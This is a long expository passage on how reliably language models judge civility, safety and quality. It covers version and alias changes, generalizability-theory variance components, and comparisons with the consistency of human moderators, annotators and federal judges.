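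Zhang and Yang also compared which proposals the old and new versions placed in the top 30%. Between versions, 37% of this group changed for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Rerunning a single version also changes the group. Beyond that run-to-run change, the new version added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Most of Mistral's 59% was therefore run-to-run variance. The new version had by far the largest effect on Gemma, even though Gemma's average had hardly changed.

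Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how accurately successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax judged four sets of chatbot answers. Accuracy improved reliably only between the smallest Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the next, with 4 billion, and only on two of the four sets. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before.

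A new version of a model, like a rerun, can change individual verdicts while accuracy stays about the same, because it corrects some mistakes and introduces a similar number of new ones.

### Aliases, silent updates and retired versions

An operator does not always know that a model's version has changed. Software requests a model by name, and some names are aliases that the provider can point to a different version at any time. In the summer of 2025, for example, "deepseek-chat" pointed to a version of DeepSeek V3 from March of that year. An operator who wants stability can often pin the model by requesting a dated version instead.

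Unannounced changes to hosted models are common enough to matter. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers checked 189 commercially hosted models hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. When they asked some of the providers for confirmation, two declined to share details, but one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks through the summer of 2025 to repeat Wikipedia pages on social issues, and counted refusals. The models' refusals changed without announcement. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic concerning Israel, for example, rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which classifies text, stayed constant between public updates. The refusals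 are only indirect evidence about how models judge conduct, because a model that refuses to repeat a page isn't giving a verdict on anyone.

With about ten pages per topic and only one run per page in each round, that rise means about four more refusals. Dai and colleagues examined the problem of relying on single runs after a similar rise for pages about abortion. They sent GPT-4.1 a page on anti-abortion movements another 100 times. It had not refused the page before, but it now refused 75 times. A page with that refusal rate would still get through a single check a quarter of the time. After the extra runs, they concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but one run per round could not have shown it.

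Borderline items can also help to detect updates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for inputs for which a model's top answers are almost equally likely, then samples them repeatedly. On these inputs, a tiny change in the model can greatly alter how often each answer appears. To detect a shift in severity, an operator can grade a fixed set of items again. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of his five version changes, while the smallest change, in Opus, required about 100.

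Pinning protects against a changed alias, but only while the provider keeps the old version available. Sunkavalli's provider withdrew his access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models attempt harmful persuasion, reports that Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice during the design of its test and that the older versions became deprecated. Jigsaw is retiring Perspective entirely, so nobody will be able to repeat that part of Fasching and Lelkes's comparison after this year.

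An operator who downloads an open model and keeps the files can continue using it after the developer retires it. The developer also can't change that copy without the operator's knowledge. A change of hardware or software can still alter close verdicts, though, because it can change how numbers are rounded.

### When a new version is an improvement

A provider could fairly object that an improved model should give some different verdicts. If the old version too often classified sarcasm as abusive, for example, the new version should do so less often.

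Zhang and Yang's study included some proposals with known flaws and some without. The newer versions of Qwen and Gemma separated the two groups much better than the older ones did, so part of the time they disagreed with the older versions, they were probably correcting mistakes. Mistral Small 3.2 separated the groups worse than the older version did. In Sunkavalli's study, four of the five newer versions had a slightly higher correlation with human scores, and the fifth stayed level.

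Whether a version is better can depend on its use. Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays slightly more like the human graders than Sonnet 4.5 did, but its kappa was lower (0.25, compared with 0.36 for Sonnet 4.5) because it gave much lower scores. It would be a reasonable upgrade for sorting a queue, but with an unchanged pass mark it would fail many essays that the human graders passed.

A more capable model does not necessarily agree more with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models choose the better of two chatbot answers in 4,000 comparisons that people had also judged. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the human voters more than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did. Han and Kim point out that because each comparison had only one human vote, this shows which models' preferences are closer to the voters', not which models' verdicts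 are more correct.

The most direct evidence of whether the new version is better would come from the posts on which the two versions disagree. A platform could find these by running both versions several times on the same posts and comparing their usual verdicts. Experienced moderators would then apply the written rule to the disputed posts without knowing which version had flagged them. Suppose the moderators side with the new version on 30 of 40 such posts and with the old one on 10. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 trials. A split of 22 to 18 would be no evidence of improvement. The platform should also check the results for each group of users, because a version can be better overall but worse for one group.

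Even when a new version of a model is better, its verdicts can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If a newspaper uses a model to rate readers' comments and the ratings improve after an update, the new version may be more lenient or the readers may have become more polite. To check, the newspaper can have both versions rate the same comments, but it has to do so before the provider withdraws the old one.

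## Splitting the variance between runs, prompts and models

Suppose the newspaper's model gives a comment a civility rating of 2, and the newspaper hides the comment. Another run, a different wording of the instructions or another model might have returned a 3. Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods that estimate how much each of these sources adds to the variation in scores. Psychologists and education researchers developed it for tests in which a pupil's mark depends partly on the question and on who marks the answer. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan contrasts it with older test theory, which divides a score into a true value and a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that error into parts, so the newspaper could find out whether its prompt, its model or chance differences between runs contribute most to it.

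### Choosing which conditions count as equivalent

The newspaper first has to choose the object of measurement, meaning what its scores should distinguish. Here the object is the comment, so differences between comments are the signal. If the newspaper instead wanted to know whether its readers had become ruder since last year, the object would be the year, and differences between the comments sampled from each year would be a source of error.

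The newspaper then has to decide which other prompts, models and runs it would have accepted in place of the ones it used. Each of these is a facet, a condition of measurement that could have been different. The newspaper might accept any wording of the prompt that leaves its rule unchanged, and any of the leading models.

The theory does not supply this list. In Brennan's example, one researcher would accept any college instructor with a PhD in English as a marker of essays, but another is interested in high school teachers, so the first researcher's results may be of little use to the second. Similarly, a newspaper that would accept any commercial model will get different figures from one that would accept only models it can run on its own computers, and both sets can be right.

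### Crossed and nested facets

Suppose the newspaper sends each of 100 comments to three models under four prompt variants, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 6,000 calls. Comments, prompts and models are crossed, because every combination occurs. Runs are nested within the combinations, because the third run of one combination has no particular connection to the third run of another, so there is no general "third run" effect to estimate.

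The newspaper could instead write separate prompts for each model, which would nest prompts within models. It could not then tell a prompt that is strict with every model from one that is strict only with the model it was written for. If each model had only one prompt, the newspaper could not even separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt, because a low average might come from either being strict. Brennan recommends crossing all the facets when estimating the variance components. An analyst can use crossed results to predict how a nested design would perform, but cannot use nested results to predict how a crossed design would perform.

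### The parts of a single rating

For items crossed with prompts and models, with runs nested inside, the theory treats each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + i + q + m + iq + im + qm + iqm + r

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and each other term is an adjustment in points for the item (i), the prompt (q), the model (m), a combination of these, or the run (r).

Suppose the average rating is 4.5 and the newspaper's comment is 1.5 points less civil than average. The prompt is slightly strict and takes off 0.2, and the model is strict with all comments and takes off 0.4. This model also reads "can't count" as a personal insult, which most models do not, and takes off another 0.6. The run happens to add 0.2, and the other adjustments are zero:

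4.5 − 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.0

The comment's universe score, which is its average score over every acceptable prompt, model and run, is 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0. The newspaper hides comments rated below 3, so this one should have stayed up. Most of the error in its rating came from the choice of model.

Nobody can work out these adjustments from a single rating, but 6,000 ratings are enough to estimate how much each kind of adjustment varies. These estimates are the variance components. The table below explains them for civility ratings and gives their values from Kishore's simulation, in which three models rate 120 written requests from 0 to 5, with four prompts and five runs. The values illustrate the method and are not evidence about any real model.

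| Component | What it means for civility ratings | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Some comments are more civil than others | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompts | Some wordings lower every comment's rating | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models | Some models are stricter with every comment | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Item-by-prompt | Wordings change which comments seem worse | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Item-by-model | Models disagree about which comments are worse | 0.154 | 9.5% |
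| Prompt-by-model | A wording makes one model stricter but not another | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Item-by-prompt-by-model | A model reacts to one comment only under one wording | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Runs | The rating changes when the same request is repeated | 0.108 | 6.7% |

Analysts estimate the run-to-run variance first, then subtract its contribution when they estimate the other components. In a simpler case, several models each rate every comment five times with the same prompt. The run-to-run variance is the variance among the five ratings that one model gives one comment, say 0.50. The analyst then averages each set of five, subtracts each comment's overall level and each model's overall severity, and measures the variance that remains, say 0.30. Averaging five runs leaves a fifth of the run-to-run variance, or 0.10, in that figure, so the item-by-model component is 0.20.

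With one run per model, the remaining variance would have been about 0.70, with no way to tell how much came from the interaction and how much from the run. A study that collects only one verdict from each configuration cannot separate the two. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about tests of AI systems.

Software for this analysis can handle some missing ratings. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no variance component changed by more than 0.001. A real model's refusals would probably not be random, so they could distort the estimates more.

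### Two kinds of error and two coefficients

Relative error is the error that matters when scores only put items in order. It includes every component that can change the order: the three interactions that involve the item, and the run. For a single rating in Kishore's data, its variance is

0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386

Absolute error is the whole difference between a rating and the item's universe score. It also includes the components that move all items up or down together: prompts, models and the prompt-by-model interaction. Its variance is

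0.386 + 0.053 + 0.077 + 0.009 = 0.525

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient = V(items) / [V(items) + relative error] = 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74

dependability coefficient = V(items) / [V(items) + absolute error] = 1.089 / 1.614 = 0.67

These values are for one rating from one configuration. Averaging several ratings reduces the error terms by amounts that depend on what varies between the ratings.

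The phone company can use the generalizability coefficient for its queue, because severity does not change the order of the messages. At the newspaper, a strict model can push a comment below the cut-off. Only the dependability coefficient includes that error, so it is the right one for any decision to remove a comment.

If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, a dependability coefficient of 0.67 means that about 19% of single ratings would fall on the wrong side of the cut-off, judged by the items' universe scores. The coefficient is therefore not the percentage of decisions that are correct.

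Some analysts use a version of the coefficient that takes the cut-off λ into account:

Φ(λ) = [V(items) + (μ − λ)²] / [V(items) + (μ − λ)² + absolute error]

With Kishore's components, it is 0.67 if the cut-off equals the average score and 0.80 if the cut-off is one point away. It rises because most items are then far from the cut-off, but the verdicts on items near the cut-off are no more reliable.

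In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested whether this version of the coefficient measures the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. With pass marks from four to seven points, 90% to 96% of its decisions were correct, but the coefficient was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even with error-free marking, it was only 0.54 to 0.68. Zhu used one model with one prompt, so the data contained no variance between judges. The coefficient counted the choice of checklist points as error, and this error comes from the test, so it would be present even with a perfect marker.

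Both coefficients also depend on how much the items differ. Zhu simulated a marker that was wrong on 4.72% of checklist points. When only the spread of the answers changed, a related reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In Kishore's data, reducing the item variance from 1.089 to 0.3 without changing any source of error would lower the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.44 and the dependability coefficient from 0.67 to 0.36. A platform that filters out the obvious cases before it measures reliability will therefore probably get low coefficients, even if its model is no worse than other platforms' models.

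### What agreement between reruns leaves out

In Kishore's simulation, the median Krippendorff's alpha between reruns was 0.93. Alpha is this high because only variance between runs counts as error. Within one configuration, a model's particular reaction to an item is the same on every run, so it looks like a real difference between items.

| What changes between the two ratings | Signal | Error | Coefficient |
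|---|---|---|---|
| Only the run | 1.367 | 0.108 | 0.93 |
| Run, prompt and model, for ranking | 1.089 | 0.386 | 0.74 |
| Run, prompt and model, for a cut-off | 1.089 | 0.525 | 0.67 |

In each of the first two rows, signal and error add up to 1.475. The coefficient falls from 0.93 to 0.74 only because 0.278 of that total moves from signal to error. It then falls to 0.67 because differences in severity add another 0.139 to the error.

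Reruns reveal 0.108 of the 0.525 in absolute error variance, or about a fifth. An estimate based only on reruns would put the typical error in a rating at 0.33 points, the square root of 0.108, when it is actually 0.72 points. If ratings followed a bell curve with the cut-off in the middle, about 12% of verdicts would differ between two runs of one configuration, and about 26% between two configurations chosen at random.

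The numbers Kishore chose determine the size of the gap but not its direction. Apart from chance errors in estimation, agreement between reruns cannot be lower than the generalizability coefficient, because the measure of agreement counts some of the error as signal.

### When the model is the standard

The figures of 0.74 and 0.67 apply when prompts and models are random facets, meaning that those in the study represent a larger set of equally acceptable ones. A facet is fixed if the operator would always use the same conditions and does not want to draw conclusions about others.

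Suppose the newspaper defines a comment as uncivil if its present model rates it uncivil. The model is then fixed, so its severity is no longer an error, and its tendency to rate particular comments higher or lower becomes part of what the newspaper wants to measure. With Kishore's variance components, the signal for one rating rises from 1.089 to 1.243, the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.84, and the dependability coefficient from 0.67 to 0.81.

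The ratings are unchanged, but the claim is narrower. The scores now describe one model's opinion of the comments and do not show what another capable model would have decided. A reader who asks whether a comment was uncivil is not asking what one particular model thought of it, so the newspaper could not honestly give that reader the higher figure. The newspaper would also have to start again when the provider withdrew the model.

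Brennan points out that an operator who fixed every facet would, by definition, have no error, and adds, "No measurement procedure is that precise!" At least one facet has to vary, and when an operator tests one configuration by repeating it, only the run varies.

### Measured shares for safety and ideology

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated the variance components from real verdicts. One test used requests from AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark, in 12 categories such as hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Four chatbots answered the requests, giving 141 request-reply pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each reply was safe. Each model judged every reply eight times for each combination of five prompt variants and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 calls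 across the three judges.

The item-by-model interaction accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The judges largely agreed on how many replies were unsafe but disagreed about which ones. No single judge caused this disagreement, since the interaction still accounted for 33% to 45% of the variance when Messing removed each judge in turn.

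Messing treated temperature as a fixed facet. Unlike two paraphrases of an instruction, temperatures 0 and 1 are not interchangeable, because the procedures that produce the verdicts differ too much.

In another test, three judges assessed the ideology of 150 items. The residual, which is the variance left over after the named components, was 9.1% of the total when the judges rated items from 1 to 5 and 31.4% when they had to choose between two options. A forced choice probably magnifies small changes. If two options are almost equal by a judge's assessment, a slight change between runs may reverse its choice, while the same change might not move a rating on a scale at all. The judges also tended to choose the second option. They did so about 81% of the time in a pilot and 66% of the time after Messing balanced the order, so the forced-choice figures partly reflect a position bias unrelated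 to ideology.

Messing then checked whether the disagreement over safety arose because the three judges differed in ability. Three sets of three models judged 24 of the safety items. The interaction accounted for 23.8% of the variance for the original judges, 28.3% for three open models and 60.6% for three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), so the more capable models did not converge on the same verdicts.

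The right comparison for the 60.6% is the original judges' 23.8% on the same 24 items, not their 43.9% on all 141. The fall from 43.9% to 23.8% shows how much these shares depend on the choice of items. The judges called about 94% of the full set safe. If the smaller set was similar, it contained only one or two clearly unsafe replies, and a few disputed items could account for most of the 60.6%.

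Messing wanted to find out how precise an average score is, but the published variance shares also give rough coefficients for a single verdict on a single item. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those shares, ignoring the smallest components.

| Data | Items | Item-by-model | Runs (residual) | Agreement between reruns | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
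| Kishore, simulated | 68% | 10% | 7% | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Ideology, rating scale | 72% | 13% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Ideology, forced choice | 13% | 30% | 31% | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Safety, 141 items | 22% | 44% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Safety, 24 items, frontier judges | 26% | 61% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.27 |

The ideology ratings are close to those in Kishore's simulation. The frontier judges on safety appear just as reliable when each is rerun, with agreement of 0.91, but their generalizability coefficient is only 0.27. A platform that tested one of these models by rerunning it would reasonably be satisfied with the result, but would not learn that two other leading models often flagged different replies as unsafe.

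The item-by-model share is larger than the run's share in four of the five rows and about equal to it in the other, the forced-choice test. In two rows, though, the run's share is around 30%, more than the share from differences between items.

The residual is also an imperfect measure of run-to-run variation. Messing's equation has no term for a judge that reacts to an item only under one wording, so any such effect ends up in the residual and makes the runs look more variable than they were. But the residual is an average over three temperatures, including 0, so a platform that uses a temperature of 1 should expect more variation than this average. The residual is also averaged over topics, and in the safety test its variance was about 30 times as large for items about sex crimes as for items about specialised advice.

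### How far this has been done for conduct

No published study appears to have split individual ratings of civility or professional conduct into all the components in Kishore's table. The closest is a study of abusive language, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, in which Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and for hate speech. They ran each model three times under each of 12 task designs, at a temperature of 1. The designs differed in whether the model judged the two categories together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The definitions were the same in every design.

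For a typical configuration, Fleiss' kappa between the three runs was 0.91. Kappa between two designs with the same model was only 0.76, even though Reiter and colleagues had already removed much of the run-to-run variation by taking the most common label from the three runs.

Differences between tweets accounted for 59% of the variance in labels for offensive language and 56% for hate speech. These shares are close to the generalizability coefficient for a single label, so the same data give 0.91 for reruns but only about 0.6 when the model and the design can change.

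These results also give a rough estimate of the other shares. A kappa of 0.91 means runs account for about 9% of the variance within a configuration. General differences in strictness between models and designs explain another 1% to 3%. That leaves roughly 30% for disagreements between configurations over particular tweets, about three times the share from runs. The share from runs would be somewhat higher if it fully included the least stable model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose kappa was between 0.19 and 0.80.

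Reiter and colleagues separated the variation due to runs, designs and models for a different quantity, the share of tweets that a configuration flags. The table gives the standard deviation due to each source, in percentage points.

| Source | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Task design, including its interaction with the model | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Model | 3.3 | 6.9 |

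When labels are totalled, runs contribute less than half a percent of the combined variance from these three sources. Their share is higher for individual labels, at 9%, because changes between runs largely cancel out in a total. A strict model shifts labels in the same direction across the whole collection, so judging more tweets does not cancel its effect. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%, although differences in strictness explain only a few percent of the variance in individual labels.

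The effect of task design also depended on the model, which is a prompt-by-model interaction. Showing six tweets at a time raised the share labelled as hate speech for three of the models and lowered it for the other four. A platform could not correct for this by applying the same adjustment to every model.

A decomposition of civility scores could look quite different, because the tweets are old, the models do not include Claude or Gemini, and offensive language is usually easier to recognise than a condescending tone. Civility is arguably more open to interpretation than offensiveness, which would tend to increase the variance from interactions, but a rating scale might reduce the run's share of the variance, as it did for ideology.

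The closest work on professional conduct is *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), in which 16 models rated teaching from transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons.

Hardy and Kim had each model rate seven aspects of a lesson under several prompts. They then split the squared gap between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, rather than the variance in the ratings themselves. The choice of model and prompt accounted for about 15% of that error, and the models largely shared the rest.

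A mistake that every model makes counts as signal in the coefficients. In Kishore's simulation, the models' built-in bias towards longer answers helped raise their item variance to 1.089, compared with 0.871 for the humans, and so raised the generalizability coefficient.

### Few models, similar prompts and rare violations

A variance estimated from three models is very imprecise. Kishore's estimate of the variance in model severity was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. With the other components unchanged, the dependability coefficient would be 0.70 if the true value were at the bottom of that range and 0.19 if it were at the top. The generalizability coefficient would not change, because it leaves severity out. The estimate for prompts, based on four wordings, had an interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

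More runs do not narrow these intervals much, because their width comes mostly from the small number of models and prompts. Kishore suggests six to ten prompt variants, which are easy to write. Suitable models are harder to find, and an operator that can test only three may have to treat them as fixed and limit its conclusions to those three.

The prompts also have to differ enough from one another. Messing had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase a single instruction, and paraphrases by one model may be more alike than instructions that several people wrote independently, so Messing describes the estimates of prompt variance as lower bounds. The small share of variance from prompts in the safety test is weak evidence that wording hardly matters, especially since Reiter and colleagues found large effects from changing the task's format.

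A faulty prompt can cause the opposite problem. In a multiple-choice test, one of Messing's five prompt variants left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance in the average score to 70%. Messing excluded the variant because it did not ask for the required form of answer. An operator has to base such exclusions on what the prompt asks for, since removing a prompt merely because it gives unusual results would hide the variation the study is meant to measure.

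For yes-or-no verdicts, the shares of variance also depend on the scale. Messing's main analysis uses probabilities. An alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a flag. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the effects of items, models and their interactions add up on this scale. The two scales give similar results when about half the items receive a flag, but different results when flags are rare. Raising the probability of a flag from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one percentage point but multiplies the odds by about ten, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds ten points but multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

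In the safety test, where about 94% of verdicts were "safe", changing the scale altered the shares considerably.

| Component | Probability scale | Log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-model | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Items within a category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Item-by-prompt | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The interaction is the largest component on both scales, so that finding is fairly secure. The run's share is uncertain and could be nearly a third or almost nothing. On the log-odds scale, the residual has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.3. If that is 1.8% of the total, the interaction has a variance of about 160, and a typical item-by-model effect multiplies the odds of a flag by several hundred thousand. Effects that large suggest that many judges gave the same verdict on an item every time, in which case the odds were extreme but the data can't be used to estimate their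 size.

The probability scale is easier to use for moderation because the run-to-run variance on it is half the flip rate. In the earlier example of two runs over 1,000 posts, the flip rate was 1.4%, so the run-to-run variance was 0.007. The total variance was 0.0263, so the run's share was 27%, which equals 1 minus the kappa of 0.73. Like kappa, the run's share depends on how common flags are, so a platform cannot take it from a study with a different base rate, even if the study used the same model and prompt.

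## How consistent human judges are

People disagree about what is rude, and one person can judge the same comment differently two weeks later. A platform that learns its model would clear a quarter of its removed posts on a second run might therefore reply that its human moderators are no more consistent. If the model varies no more than the moderators it replaces, its variance is a weak reason to keep the moderators.

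### Disputes between Reddit moderators

Some Reddit communities publish a log of what their moderators approve and remove. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyses five years of these logs from 24 communities, mostly political or controversial ones. The logs contain 4.3 million decisions on 3.7 million comments, made by 783 people and 67 bots. The logs stop in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so language models should have had little influence on the decisions.

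A comment counts as disputed if different moderators made opposite decisions on it. Alipour and colleagues report that 13.5% of decisions, or about one in seven, were on disputed comments. Each disputed comment received at least two decisions, so at most about 8% of comments could have been disputed.

Many of the disputes involve bots, though the published figures conflict on how many. According to one passage, people alone account for 54% of the disputed decisions, which would be about 7% of all decisions. According to another, 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person, and only 8% began and ended with people, which would be about 1% of all decisions. The bots tended to remove too much. For example, one keyword filter caught "tren" inside "entrenched".

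These logs don't measure how often two moderators would disagree if both judged every comment independently. A comment that only one moderator handled counts as undisputed, even if a colleague would have reversed the decision. Moderators who stepped in later were also reviewing an existing decision instead of judging the comment independently.

The logs are more useful for showing which cases divide moderators. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Harassment, hate speech and brigading (members of one community descending on another to disrupt it) were also more common among disputed cases. Moderators rarely disagreed about spam, links or formatting, where they do not have to guess what the author meant. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had on average 51 days more experience than that colleague.

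Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models a sample of 24,000 cases, along with each community's description and rules, and asked them whether to approve or remove each comment. They measured macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on approvals and removals. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The models scored 0.58 to 0.61 on undisputed cases that only people had handled, and 0.39 to 0.52 on disputes between people.

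This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Their answers were scored against the last moderator's decision, and in every disputed case another moderator had decided the opposite. The models saw only the comment, although almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put the whole conversation under review. The models scored 0.6 on undisputed cases, which suggests that the text alone often did not explain the decision. The models are also no longer current.

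### Agreement between people, and with themselves

When people label comments independently, their agreement depends heavily on the question. The pairs of moderators who judged rudeness on Bluesky agreed 83–92% of the time. In *HateBR* (2021), experts labelling Brazilian Instagram comments reached a kappa of 0.75 on whether a comment was offensive, but only 0.47 on how offensive it was. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators agreed 66% of the time on whether a comment was stigmatising, and agreement fell to 39% in a round with a new annotator.

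Some of this disagreement comes from different thresholds rather than carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined pairs of annotations in which one annotator called a post hateful and the other called it merely offensive. In 73% of these pairs, the annotators had highlighted substantially overlapping words as the reason for their labels.

Researchers seldom check whether people give the same label when asked again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported such a check. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts as offensive or not, twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their own label 74.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.27) and agreed with each other 68.3% of the time (a kappa of 0.05). The same team's earlier work on hate speech found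 a similar rate of self-agreement, 74.5%.

Two workers disagreed on 31.7% of labels, and a single worker disagreed with their own earlier label on 25.6%. By the same reasoning that gave the noise floor for reworded prompts, lasting differences between the workers add the remaining 6.1 points. About four fifths of the disagreement between two workers would therefore have appeared if one worker had labeled the same items twice.

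Professional moderators judging ordinary comments would probably be much more consistent than the annotators in this study. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and they acknowledge that inattention may explain some of the inconsistency. Two studies they cite also found that people became less consistent as the time between labels grew.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

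*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case and divides it into three parts, which correspond closely to the variance components for models.

| Kind of noise | In people | In models |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One judge is stricter than another across all cases | Severity |
| Pattern | Judges differ over which cases are worse | Item-by-model interaction |
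| Occasion | One judge decides the same case differently on another day | Run-to-run variance |

Occasion noise in people comes from things like tiredness, mood and haste, while in models it comes from random sampling and server load. Neighbouring comments can influence both. Xie and Alanwar point to older research in which people rated items relative to the others they had seen. A platform can avoid this effect in a model by sending it one comment at a time, but a moderator will still remember the previous comment.

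The closest human counterpart to a reworded prompt would be two teams of moderators with differently worded versions of the same manual. The counterpart isn't exact, because moderators normally work from one manual.

Language models, unlike keyword filters, can produce different outputs from the same input. They are therefore an exception to Sibony and Sunstein's claim, in a summary of *Noise*, that algorithms are noise-free because the same input should produce the same output. Even a perfectly repeatable model would remove only occasion noise, which is the variation in one judge's decisions about the same case at different times.

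Sibony and Sunstein also say that pattern noise is often the largest of the three. But occasion noise was the main source of disagreement among Abercrombie's crowdworkers, perhaps because the texts were so hard to classify.

### A noise audit of federal judges

A noise audit gives the same cases to many judges and measures how far their decisions differ. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports a 1979 survey in which US federal judges each sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders, described by seven facts such as the crime, the offender's record and the amount of money involved. The average prison term was seven years, and according to Sibony and Sunstein, two judges chosen at random differed by 3.5 years.

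The table shows how the variance divides for the 208 judges in the analysis.

| Source of variance | Length of prison term | Whether to imprison |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% | 37% |
| Judge's general severity | 21% | 10% |
| Interactions | 34% | 53% |

If these shares are treated as variance components, a prison term set by one judge has a generalizability coefficient of about 45/79, or 0.57, and a dependability coefficient of 0.45. For the decision to imprison, the coefficients are about 0.41 and 0.37. Judges' general severity matters less for that decision than for the length of the term, and interactions matter more.

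Much of the interaction is pattern noise, which is differences in how judges reacted to particular facts. These differences explain 23% of the variance in prison terms. Half of that comes from the type of crime, because judges disagreed about how much worse bank robbery was than fraud. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so the audit could not measure any occasion noise separately from the interaction.

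A card listing seven facts gives a judge much less information than a trial. Using real cases, Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that two typical federal judges differed by about 17% in their average sentence in 1986–87, before national sentencing guidelines, and by about 11% in the first years after. These figures measure only level noise, the differences in judges' average severity, so they can miss a judge who is harsh on robbers and lenient on fraudsters but has an ordinary average.

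### Making the comparison fair

A model's agreement with itself should be compared with one person's agreement with themselves on two occasions, not with agreement between different people. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts for empathy twice, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 between the two rounds. Alpha between models from two different families was 0.80, which is the figure to compare with agreement between two people. Agreement between the models and crowdworkers was notably lower.

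Comparisons between human and model consistency should also use the same items and the same statistic. In the study by Reiter and colleagues, reruns of one configuration reached a kappa of 0.91 on tweets. The crowdworkers in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues reached 0.27, but that study deliberately used difficult texts. The same crowdworker labels look more consistent when reported as 74.4% agreement instead of kappa.

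A comparison of human and model consistency should give both the same rule, rather than a detailed policy for the model and one sentence for the people. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), annotators who applied the definition in Malta's Criminal Code had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, while another group, who answered a series of more specific questions, had a kappa of 0.69.

A single model run should be compared with a single human judgment. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used Gemma 4 to score discussion messages on qualities such as respect for groups, and took the consensus of three runs as the final score. That is sensible for research, but the reliability of a consensus cannot be compared with that of one moderator reading a message once.

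Sachdeva and Boudol come closest to meeting all these conditions. They asked people and nine models the same questions about the same comments. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for four of the questions.

| Question | Between people | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Insult | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Humiliation | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On this evidence, two models from different companies agree more about a comment than two members of the public do, though this may be partly because the models learned from similar text.

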